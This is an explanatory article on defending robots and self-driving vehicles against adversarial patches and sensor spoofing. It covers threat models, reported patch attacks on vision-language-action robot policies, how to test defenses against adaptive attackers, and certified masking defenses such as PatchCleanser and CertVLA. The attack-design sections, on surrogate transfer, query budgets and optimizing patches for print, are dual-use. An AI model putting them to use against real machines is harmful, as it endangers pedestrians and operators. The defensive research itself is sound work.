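# Defenses against adversarial patches and sensor spoofing for robots and self-driving vehicles

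## What do physical attacks on a robot or vehicle do, and how is a defense judged?

Robots, drones and self-driving cars use sensors such as cameras, lidar (which times laser pulses), radar and satellite navigation receivers. These supply readings many times a second, and software called an embodied controller turns the readings into steering, braking or the movement of an arm.

An attacker can mislead a robot or vehicle without changing its code. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that covers one region of the camera's view and is designed to cause errors in a vision model. Sensor spoofing sends forged signals to a sensor so that it gives false readings. Both work from outside the machine, so passwords and encrypted networks do not stop them.

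Researchers have developed defenses that hide or erase suspicious parts of the image, compare frames or sensors with each other, check readings against the machine's own motion, authenticate signals, or train the model on disturbed inputs. Showing that a defense works is harder than showing that an attack works, because one filmed success proves an attack is possible, but a defense also has to stop patches and signals that nobody has designed yet.

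### The control loop and where attacks enter

Take a robot arm with the instruction to put a bottle into a pot. An overhead camera takes a picture, a neural network maps the picture and the instruction to a small movement, the motors carry it out, and the camera takes the next picture. A network that does this whole job, from images and a written instruction directly to robot actions, is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the loop as two equations:

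aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the image at step t, l the instruction, aₜ the action, sₜ the state of the robot and its surroundings, and T the physical effect of the action. The next image shows the new state, and the loop repeats. Many self-driving cars split f into stages: a perception model lists the objects and lanes around the car, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking.

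A patch enters at xₜ by overwriting some pixels, and everything downstream works on the altered image. An adversarial texture enters at the same point but covers the surface of an object, so its appearance in the image changes with the viewpoint; *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one on a ball in the robot's workspace. Forged lidar and radar echoes enter earlier, during the measurement. Both sensors can infer distance from the time a signal takes to return (half that time multiplied by the speed of light), so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late places an object 15 meters too far away, and the perception model receives well-formed but false data. A false satellite position bypasses perception and corrupts the vehicle's estimate of where it is, so the planner may follow a correctly perceived road from the wrong place on the map. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based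 Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also lists attacks that use clothing, light and sound.

A machine runs in closed loop when each action changes what the sensors record next, so one error can affect later steps. If a photo-sorting program mislabels one picture, the next picture stays the same. But a robot that reaches ten centimeters too far left for a bottle takes its next picture from the wrong place, perhaps with the bottle now on its side, and has to recover from a scene its training may never have covered. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) describes such persistent adversarial effects in VLAs.

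Feedback can also help a robot correct errors caused by an attack. Wang and colleagues found short, tightly constrained motions harder to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations before the task ended. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that a real Franka arm froze when they put a printed patch in its camera view, resumed when they removed the patch, and froze again when they put it back. The arm probably recovered easily because freezing had disturbed nothing, whereas a dropped bottle would have stayed on the floor after the patch was removed.

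### What the attacker controls and knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker may control and what the attacker knows. For a patch, the main limit is area. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a square of 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the view. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to existing advertising panels, either one square meter on a bus shelter or two meters by one on a highway billboard. Wang and colleagues also limit timing, so that the attacker sees only the opening frames of a run (40 by default, in tasks of up to 520 steps) and must then commit to one fixed patch. For spoofing, the limits are the signal's strength and direction, the number of false echoes it carries, and whether the attacker can synchronize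 it with the sensor's pulses.

Attackers' knowledge of the model varies as widely. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which takes many queries. Fernandez and colleagues needed about 6,000 per patch, and Han and colleagues set a default budget of 204,800. An attacker without that access can design the patch on a similar public model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLA-Hijack* and report an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 victim models.

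An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it. Assuming such an attacker is sensible for a commercial product, because a manufacturer that ships the same defense in thousands of machines cannot count on keeping it secret.

Unlike a purely digital attack, a printed patch must work while the distance, angle and light change with every frame, and the attacker cannot alter it after printing. Attackers therefore optimize the patch for its average effect over many random viewing conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. Fernandez and colleagues averaged over five random variants per candidate patch, with shifts of up to five pixels and slight changes in brightness and contrast. Their patches worked best at 10 to 25 meters and failed beyond 30 meters or under 5, where they appeared too small or too distorted. These limits offer little protection,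 because the patches work best at the distances at which a car in town has to decide whether to brake. Wang and colleagues kept their printed patch roughly facing the camera, so their real-robot result does not extend to oblique views.

### What recent patches have done to robot policies

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence from a physical robot. They printed a patch 18 centimeters square, mounted it on a rigid support in the workspace, and used OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, to control a ROKAE arm for 50 runs per task with the patch and 50 without. The patch reduced successful runs from 36 to 6 when the task was to put a bottle into a pot, and from 29 to 4 when it was to move a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

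The comparison was with an empty scene, but even a harmless picture can make a robot fail more often. Han and colleagues found in simulation that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks in an unaltered scene and 39.5% with an unoptimized picture in view. Lu and colleagues measured a loss of about 5 points from a patch of random noise. Both effects are much smaller than the 50 and 60 points lost on the real arm, but a test of any defense should include a harmless picture so that failures any picture would cause aren't attributed to the attack.

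The other main numbers come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks. The table converts Han and colleagues' failure rates into success rates.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Test | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Partial access to the victim model | Real arm, two tasks | 72% and 58% | 12% and 8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Surrogate only | Simulator, OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% |
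| Lu and colleagues | Surrogate only | Simulator, π0 | 92% | 86% |
| Han and colleagues | Queries to the victim | Simulator, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 14% |
| Han and colleagues | Queries to the victim | Simulator, π0-FAST | 85.5% | 0% |

Results labeled "physical" in this literature do not always come from a real robot. Lu and colleagues use the label for a second set of results, in which success on OpenVLA-oft-w falls only to 40.25%, but they designed these patches on real-world footage and then tested them in the simulator. They also ran trials of three tasks on a real robot. All three tasks failed, and they present these results as qualitative. Han and colleagues likewise give no success count for their Franka demonstration.

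How well an attack transfers depends heavily on how closely the target model is related to the surrogate. OpenVLA-oft-w is a retrained descendant of the surrogate. π0 differs from the surrogate in architecture, training data and how it produces actions, and the same method lowered its performance by only 6 points.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why patches transfer between models. Several attacks that optimize only action error produce patches that resemble a robot gripper. Lu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to one model, which hampers transfer. Fu and colleagues argue instead that a VLA must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that resembles an arm exploits something every such model has learned. In their tests, a plain picture of a robot arm transferred better than several optimized patches, which is hard to explain by overfitting.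 *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports their explanation with an analysis of one such attack, which produced strong robot-like features at the patch's location, a "phantom robot". If this explanation is right, a defense could check the image against the sensors in the arm's joints, which measure its true position without using the camera.

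### Certified and empirical defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given output. An empirical defense has been tested against particular attacks but has no such proof.

Proofs that a defense withstands patches usually rely on covering part of the image. Double masking, for example, hides regions with pairs of masks and checks that the model's answer stays the same. *CertVLA* (2026) applies this idea to robot actions. It claims that, against any adaptive attacker confined to a bounded region, every action in a certified run is consistent with what the model would have predicted with the attack covered. This consistency implies success at the task only if the run would also have been correct with the masks in place.

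No test can provide a guarantee of that kind, but the guarantee holds only within its stated limits. If the limit is a share of the image, a patch within it at ten meters may be well outside it at five, because halving the camera's distance doubles the patch's width in the image and quadruples its area. Attackers can also choose a kind of change that the proof doesn't cover. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) warns against assuming that certified defenses withstand adaptive attacks, and cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues as a counterexample.

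### How to test against an adaptive attacker

Most white-box attacks find their patch by following a gradient. The attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would raise the model's error, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. A defense can disrupt this search without eliminating the harmful patches, so they still exist but are harder to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined uncertified defenses from one conference that claimed to withstand white-box attackers, and found that 7 of 9 relied on this effect.

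The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defense can make gradients useless to an attacker. Some defenses contain a step with no usable derivative. Some randomize the network or its input, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. Others chain many network evaluations together until the gradient explodes or vanishes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat the original claim that defensive distillation, an early defense, cut successful attacks from 95% to below 0.5%, and they attribute the improvement to gradients that shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. Gradients that small leave a gradient-based attack with no direction to search in, so its failure doesn't show that no adversarial inputs remain.

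Designers began testing their defenses more rigorously, but the tests were often still inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

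The core of a proper test can still be written down. If D is the defense's processing of the image, r its random choices and A its alarm score, the tester looks for the permitted patch p that maximizes the average of

L(f(D(x ⊕ p; r), l)) − λ·A(x ⊕ p; r)

where x ⊕ p is the image with the patch in it, L measures how wrong the resulting action is, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying undetected. An attack that leaves out D and A is aimed at an undefended machine. The average runs over images, viewing conditions and also over r, because a patch that beats one random draw may fail on the next. Where D contains a step without a derivative, the tester runs the real step when computing the output and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

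An attack should also do more harm when it is given a larger budget, such as a bigger patch or more queries. In the patch-size test by Lu and colleagues, average success fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. If the harm doesn't grow, that suggests the attack's search is broken. Han and colleagues tested a rival black-box method that caused failures 40% to 48% of the time, even when they allowed it sixteen times as many queries. Their harmless picture alone had caused failures 39.5% of the time, so a defense tested only against that rival would have looked excellent.

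Another warning sign, given in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is a black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails, since an attacker with more information should never do worse. A test that shows none of these signs may still be flawed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual list of five signs misses some cases.

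Testing with only a transferred patch can make a robot model look safer than it is. π0 seems almost immune if judged by Lu and colleagues' transferred patch. When Han and colleagues ran that attack on the related π0-FAST, the model failed 26% of the time, hardly more than the 20.8% with a harmless picture. Their own attack, which queried π0-FAST directly, made it fail every time. Their interest in making the rival attack look weak doesn't affect that 100% result.

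### What the numbers measure

Many studies count errors per frame, meaning the share of images on which the output is wrong. But the closed-loop result, such as whether the arm finished the task or the car stayed on the road, is what ultimately matters. Fernandez and colleagues tested three driving models in the CARLA simulator. With an adversarial patch, the models gave unsafe advice, such as accelerating toward a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The errors came in unbroken runs of six to eight frames, sampled half a second apart. Six frames span about three seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h covers 25 meters. These errors could plausibly cause a collision, but the study did not count crashes.

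Intermediate measures, such as detection rates and single-step errors, can also be misleading. One of their models, LeapVAD, still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames at the crosswalk, yet gave the unsafe advice in 68.4%. It must therefore have done both in at least 16.6% of frames, so a defense that restores detection may leave the action wrong. In manipulation, Wang and colleagues found that a rival attack pushed the arm off course only briefly and the arm usually recovered, so large deviations at single steps do not always make the task fail.

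Five measures recur in evaluations of defenses. Clean success is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and it should be reported for both the defended and undefended systems. Attacked success is the same share under a named attack. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raised average success under printed patches on a physical PiPER arm from 20.3% to 45.8%, a large gain, though the arm still failed more than half the time. Attack papers usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of tasks failed under attack, including those the robot would have failed anyway.

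Certified success is the share of cases that are both correct and covered by the proof. For a given system and attack limits, the success rate under the strongest possible attack lies between certified success and the lowest success rate testers have produced by attacking the system so far. If the gap between these two figures is wide, the defense's worst-case performance remains uncertain.

The false alarm rate is the share of attack-free frames, or of attack-free runs, in which the defense reports an attack. The unit matters because one false alarm per thousand frames, at ten frames a second, interrupts the machine every 100 seconds on average. Added delay is the extra time the defense takes per control step. A car at 85 km/h, the speed in the billboard test, travels 2.4 meters during a delay of a tenth of a second. A robot arm waiting for its next command either pauses or continues with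 an old one.

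## Can it be proved that no patch of a given size changes a prediction?

For some images, it can be proved that no patch up to a given size will change an image classifier's prediction. Each proof covers one image and shows that the defended classifier returns the correct label wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever the patch contains. The share of test images with such a proof ranges from under 5% for one traffic-sign classifier to over 95% on an easy ten-class benchmark.

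### Early certificates

Nobody can test every possible patch, so the first certificates bounded how far a patch's influence could spread inside the network. Chiang and colleagues built the earliest one from interval bounds. They let every pixel under the patch take any value from black to white, then computed the lowest and highest values each unit could have, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no patch in that position can change the prediction. The intervals widen at each layer unless training keeps them narrow. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) points out that this training takes so much computation that the method works only for small networks and low-resolution images.

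Derandomized smoothing replaces the intervals with a vote. A network classifies many small crops of the image separately, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If a patch can touch at most Δ crops, it can move at most Δ votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so it cannot change the prediction when the lead is more than 2Δ votes. But each crop shows very little of the object, so accuracy is low. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method classifies 44.4% of clean images correctly and certifies 14.0% against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

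Other designs limit the receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect a given feature inside the network. A patch p pixels wide can corrupt at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features along each axis, where r is the width of each receptive field and s is the distance between the centers of neighboring fields, both in pixels. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel receptive fields and a spacing of 8, that is 6 features per axis, or 36 in all. The network then clips the features or takes a vote among them to keep 36 corrupted ones from outweighing the rest. PatchGuard, the best known of these defenses, reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet, while ordinary networks at the time classified more than 80% of clean images correctly.

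### Double masking

PatchCleanser removed the restriction on the network, so it works with any ordinary classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, runs the classifier on each covered copy and compares the predictions. Unlike methods that find and erase a patch, it doesn't need to locate the patch, as long as one of the squares covers it completely.

A covering mask set is a set of masks such that any patch up to a given size is completely hidden by at least one of them. Take a single row of pixels, a patch p pixels long, and masks m pixels long that start s pixels apart (s is called the stride). The first mask covers pixels 0 to m − 1. A patch that sticks out at its far end must start at pixel m − p + 1 or later. The second mask starts at pixel s, so no patch slips between the two masks as long as s is at most m − p + 1. The smallest mask that works is therefore

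m = p + s − 1

or patch size plus stride minus one. In two dimensions the same calculation applies separately to width and height.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used images 128 pixels square, a patch 20 pixels square and six mask positions per axis. The patch has 128 − 20 + 1 = 109 possible positions along each axis, and dividing these among six masks gives a stride of 19 after rounding up. Each mask is therefore 20 + 19 − 1 = 38 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 19, 38, 57, 76 and 90 along each axis, with the last one shifted back to end at the image's edge. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks. Each mask hides 8.8% of the image, although the patch covers only 2.4%. Using fewer masks would reduce computation, but each would have to be larger and hide more of the image.

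The defense classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and then applies this rule:

1. Case I: if all 36 predictions agree, return that label.
2. Case II: otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority label, leave it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all of these two-mask predictions match the first mask's own prediction, return it.
3. Case III: if no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

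The second round checks whether an answer stays the same under further masking. A simple vote across the 36 copies would not be enough, because a patch may remain at least partly visible in most of them, and the attacker could then win the vote.

To certify an image, a tester runs the classifier on the clean image with every pair of masks and checks each prediction against the true label. A mask paired with itself counts as a single mask, so 36 masks give 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 predictions. The image is certified if all 666 are correct.

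Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, and let M be a mask that hides the patch. With M applied to both, the attacked image and the clean image are identical. Every prediction that involves M is therefore one of the 666 that the tester has already found correct.

In Case I all single-mask predictions agree, and the one with M is correct, so they are all correct.

In Case II, suppose a mask that gives a wrong prediction enters the second round. One of the second-round masks is M, and with M in place the prediction is correct. Because this prediction disagrees with the wrong label, the defense discards that label, so only a correct label can pass.

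The defense reaches Case III only if the majority label is correct. If the majority label were wrong, the prediction with M, which is correct, would be in the minority and go through the second round. All its two-mask predictions involve M and are correct, so it would pass, and the defense would return the correct label under Case II.

This argument holds whatever the patch looks like and whatever the attacker knows, so nobody has to design adaptive attacks to check the result. Whether an image passes the test depends on how well the classifier handles clean images with parts missing. An image that fails may still be safe, but there is no proof that it is.

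### Traffic signs

Saxena and colleagues tested the defense on a German benchmark with 43 classes of road sign. A normally trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognized 99.2% of clean signs without the defense and 96.1% with it, but only 4.8% of the signs could be certified. The defense can still choose the right label when some masked predictions are wrong, but a sign can be certified only if all 666 are correct.

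Masks over the center of a sign hide the details that identify it. In a smaller network with the same ordinary training, a mask at the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four masks over the center caused 50% to 59%. Without their digits, signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h look the same, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on images covered by two masks from the defense's own set. Half the time they drew one mask from the 16 nearest the center, and otherwise they drew both from all 36. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while defended clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%, or about one more misread sign in every 42. The masks and the rule stayed the same, so the proof still applies.

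A related method helps on ordinary photographs. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained on the most harmful masks instead of random ones. They found the mask that most increased the classifier's error, then the most harmful second mask to add to it, which takes 71 runs of the network instead of 666. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.1% to 62.3% against a patch covering 3% of the pixels. They also found images in which two masks hid the whole object, and no training can help with those. Some of the 40% of traffic signs that remain uncertified probably can't be certified for the same reason.

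The traffic-sign study also tested actual patches, which lowered the normally trained network's accuracy to 76.6%. Adding the defense lowered it further, to 74.6%, because the network misread so many masked signs. After training on masked images, the defended network reached 85.7%. But Saxena and colleagues designed the patches against the undefended classifier, so accuracy under the worst possible patch is between 60.0% and 85.7%.

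The evaluation used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, with each network trained once and all patches inserted digitally. A second training run would give somewhat different numbers, though chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 55 points. The bigger limitation is that the benchmark's pictures are already close crops of signs. In a car, another program has to find the sign in the camera's view and crop it, and the certificate does not cover that step. With close crops, a sticker keeps the same share of the image as the car approaches, and on a 60-centimeter sign that fills the crop, the limit is a sticker about 9 centimeters wide.

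### What the proof costs in computation

In its original ImageNet evaluation, PatchCleanser achieved 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The same network without a defense had 84.8% clean accuracy, so the defense lowered it by less than one percentage point. Certified accuracy was more than double PatchGuard's. PatchCleanser's main drawback was the extra time it needed.

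Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, compared the speed of these defenses on one workstation graphics card. Their figures for PatchCleanser are slightly lower than the original ones because they trained the network on less data.

| Defense (ImageNet, 2% patch) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B network) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
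| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate setting | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, fastest setting | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

At 2.1 images per second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 6.6 meters between labels. These processing speeds are for clean images, which usually need only the first round of masking. An attacker who makes the first-round predictions disagree can force a second round and raise the number of predictions from 36 to as many as 666. The label would still be correct on a certified image, but it could arrive much later, and the certificate doesn't limit the delay.

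PatchCURE saves time by moving the masks from the image into the network. The first layers run only once, and their receptive fields are small, so the patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. Double masking then covers blocks of features instead of pixels, and only the remaining layers run again for each mask. If the masking comes just before the last layer, the repeated work takes almost no time. The fastest version runs almost as fast as the undefended network, but its certified accuracy is 17 points lower than PatchCleanser's, and it loses 4 points of clean accuracy. A designer can choose settings in between by masking at an earlier layer.

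Certification is also easier if the defense only has to detect an attack. An earlier method, Minority Reports, raises an alarm whenever the single-mask predictions disagree. Certification requires only that the single-mask predictions be correct, because the mask that hides the patch then restores the correct label, so the predictions cannot all agree on a wrong one. With the same kind of network, this certifies 74.3% of ImageNet images. Clean accuracy also drops to 74.3%, because an alarm on an unattacked image counts as an error. An attacker can also set off the alarm at will, which is a serious weakness in a vehicle with no driver to take over.

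In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim to recover the correct label after a single round of masking. In their main tests, at least six masks cover each possible patch position. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defense returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13 percentage points above PatchCleanser.

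The 75.5% figure needs caution because the paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position, but not that counting to six finds the right label when an attacker controls the other predictions. If one prediction is correct even though its mask does not hide the patch, the correct label appears seven times. The defense then falls back on the majority label, which may be wrong. PatchCleanser's second round prevents this kind of manipulation. The 75.5% is also very close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports, so it may measure how often single-mask predictions are correct, which is enough to certify an alarm but not a recovered label.

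The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But by CertMask's formula, the 2% setting needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions. Lyu and colleagues report no running times that would show which method is faster.

### Several objects in one picture

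A car needs to know whether a street scene contains several kinds of object, such as pedestrians, bicycles and traffic lights, and a patch might hide one of them or make the car detect one that isn't there. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) splits the task into one yes-or-no question per class and applies a certified defense such as PatchCleanser to each.

Together, the certificates guarantee minimum scores. If a picture contains three kinds of object and the defense certifies two of the three "yes" answers, no permitted patch can push recall (the share of present classes that the classifier reports) below two thirds. Precision, the share of reported classes that are present, has a similar lower bound, calculated by counting every uncertified "no" as a possible false alarm. Jacob and colleagues also tighten the bounds for an attacker with only one patch. If the pedestrian is vulnerable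 only to a patch on the left and the bicycle only to one on the right, a single small patch cannot hide both.

On MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes, an undefended network reached an average precision of 91.1%. PatchDEMUX reached 85.3% on clean images, with a guaranteed 44.9% under attack. On the simpler PASCAL VOC benchmark, the figures were 96.1%, 92.6% and 56.0%. The loss on clean images was almost 6 points on MS-COCO, compared with less than one point on single-label ImageNet.

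These certificates establish that a pedestrian is in the picture but not where, and a planner needs the position. Object detectors draw a box around each object, so a certificate for a detector must specify how much of the object the box still has to cover. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, two certified defenses for detectors, address patches that make an object disappear, so their guarantees do not rule out a patch that creates a false obstacle and makes the car brake. CertVLA deals with robot actions, which are continuous movements and have no fixed list of labels.

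### Patch size, shape and number

The designer has to choose the maximum patch size before building the mask set. Overestimating it is safer than underestimating it and lowers clean accuracy only slightly. When Xiang and colleagues raised the limit from 32 pixels to 112 on images 224 pixels wide, enough for a patch to fill a quarter of the picture, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy stayed above 80%. Certified accuracy fell from about 62% at 32 pixels to 46.1% at 64 and 20.5% at 112.

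A long thin strip can have the same area as a small square and still stick out from under every square mask. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, PatchCleanser needs masks for six shapes. For example, a patch between 13 and 23 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide within that limit, so masks designed for a patch of 23 by 38 pixels cover it. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% for all rectangles. The same masks cover an irregular sticker if the smallest rectangle around it is within the size limit.

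Predictions are harder to certify against several patches than against one. Hiding two patches in different places takes two masks at once, and certification then requires checking combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 combinations instead of the 666 for a single patch. On the same 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against one patch of 2%, although the attacker controlled the same number of pixels. An attacker who can put up one poster can usually put up two, so the single-patch figures are probably too optimistic for vehicles.

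The proof also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A real poster can cast a shadow, and a bright one can make the camera darken the rest of the image. The proof doesn't cover these changes, though small ones may not matter in practice.

### What a certificate means when nobody knows the true label

All the certified accuracies so far come from test images with known labels, but a car on the road has no label to check its prediction against. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore an estimate for a population of images that resemble the test set. It does not show whether a particular sign on the road belongs to the safe 62.1%, and Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to provide guarantees for individual real-world images.

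One remedy is to check whether all two-mask predictions agree with the classifier's own prediction on the unmasked image, rather than with the true label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check fails whenever a patch has changed the prediction on an image that was certifiable when clean. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which disagrees with the changed prediction. The car would therefore receive certificates in ordinary traffic but not under a successful attack. A missing certificate would also make a poor alarm, because up to 36.5% of clean ImageNet images lack one with small patches of 16 pixels.

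MRCert can certify some attacked images by using up to four masks. If no pair of masks changes the prediction, it treats the image as free of any harmful patch and issues a certificate if no set of three masks changes the prediction. If some pair does change it, MRCert looks for one mask whose prediction stays the same when any two more are added. It returns that prediction and issues a certificate if adding any three more masks also leaves it unchanged. The extra masks are necessary because the certificate has to hold for every image that differs from the attacked one by a further patch, and some of those images contain two patches.

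Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the images whose prediction had changed, MRCert gave the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE could certify none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert did so for 24.8%. But its overall accuracy under the 32-pixel attack was lower, at 49.0% compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE.

Even this certificate depends on assumptions that a car cannot check. The image must contain at most one patch within the size limit, and the classifier must be able to label the scene correctly without the patch. If it would misread the clean sign, MRCert can certify the wrong label. MRCert is also slow. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

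## Can such a proof cover a whole sequence of robot actions?

A proof can cover every action in a robot's run, but it guarantees less than a certificate for a label. The defense in *CertVLA* guarantees that each certified action is close to one the model would have chosen with the patch hidden. *CertVLA* assumes, but does not prove, that such actions complete the task. Other proofs guarantee a minimum for a policy's average score over whole runs, but they assume limits on the attacker that don't suit patches.

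### Why label certificates do not carry over

Double masking accepts an answer when predictions on differently masked images are identical. This can work for labels, such as "stop" for a road sign, but two masked images of a bottle will almost never produce exactly the same arm movement. Requiring identical actions would therefore reject nearly everything, even without an attacker. A defense for robots needs a threshold for how much disagreement between actions is normal.

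Certifying a sequence of actions is harder because a robot's later pictures depend on its earlier actions. A tester can certify an existing picture of a traffic sign in advance, but a robot's defense has to run its checks during the task, on the attacked images, without knowing the right action. A single failed check also leaves the run without a complete certificate. If each check passed 99% of the time, independently of the others, a run with 50 checks would pass them all only about 60% of the time.

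### Measuring disagreement between actions

CertVLA protects VLAs that return action chunks. A chunk lists the next H steps, with D numbers for each step (seven for the arm in CertVLA's physical test). The controller carries out the first h steps and then queries the model for a new chunk.

The attacker may replace every pixel in one region of each camera view, as long as the region fits inside a P by P pixel square. The region may move between queries. The defense uses a covering mask set, so at least one mask always hides the whole region.

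At each query, the defense covers the image with one mask and computes an action, called an anchor. It then adds a second mask and computes the action again. The distance between the double-masked action A and the anchor B is

d(A, B) = (1 / hD) · Σ |A − B| / η(B)

where the sum runs over all D numbers in the h steps that the controller will carry out. η(B) is the largest change that each number could make from its value in B without leaving its permitted range. Suppose a number can lie between −1 and 1 and the anchor sets it to 0.2. The largest possible change is 1.2, so a double-masked value of 0.5 contributes 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25 to the sum.

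Because d is an average, it can stay small despite one serious error. In a seven-number action, a completely reversed gripper command adds at most 1/7, or about 0.14, to d, even if it makes the robot drop the bottle.

Some masks change the action more than others. A mask over the bottle probably matters more than one over an empty corner of the table. The defense measures these differences on clean episodes, which are complete runs without an attack. For each ordered pair of masks i and j, it takes the 95th percentile of the clean distances as the normal scale Qᵢⱼ, and then computes

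zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / (Qᵢⱼ + ε)

where Aᵢ is the anchor, Aᵢⱼ is the double-masked action and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means that the two actions differ about as much as they do at the 95th percentile of clean queries.

This scaling prevents many false rejections, but it allows the largest deviations where masks disturb the action most. An adaptive attacker would probably put the patch in one of those places, such as beside the object the robot has to grasp.

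### From single checks to a whole run

The defense combines the checks into one score for each episode:

S = max over queries, min over anchors, max over second masks, of zᵢⱼ

Take a query with only three masks. A mask added to itself changes nothing, so its disagreement is zero.

| Anchor | Second mask 1 | Second mask 2 | Second mask 3 | Worst check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
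| Mask 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mask 3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 |

Mask 2 gives the most consistent anchor, so this query scores 1.1. If the other queries in the episode score 0.9 and 1.6, the episode scores 1.6, the highest of the three.

The defense then uses conformal calibration to set a threshold τ, the highest acceptable score. It computes S for n further clean episodes, sorts the results from low to high, and sets τ to the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If future clean episodes come from the same conditions as the calibration episodes, at least a share 1 − α of them will score no higher than τ. With 99 calibration episodes, α = 0.5 selects the 50th score and α = 0.05 selects the 95th. A smaller α therefore rejects fewer clean runs, but it lets certified actions differ more from the patch-free ones.

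During a task, the defense tries the anchors one at a time. It drops an anchor as soon as any second mask gives a disagreement above τ, and it carries out the first anchor that passes every check. If no anchor passes, it uses the one with the lowest score recorded so far and marks the query as uncertified. An episode is certified only if every query in it is certified.

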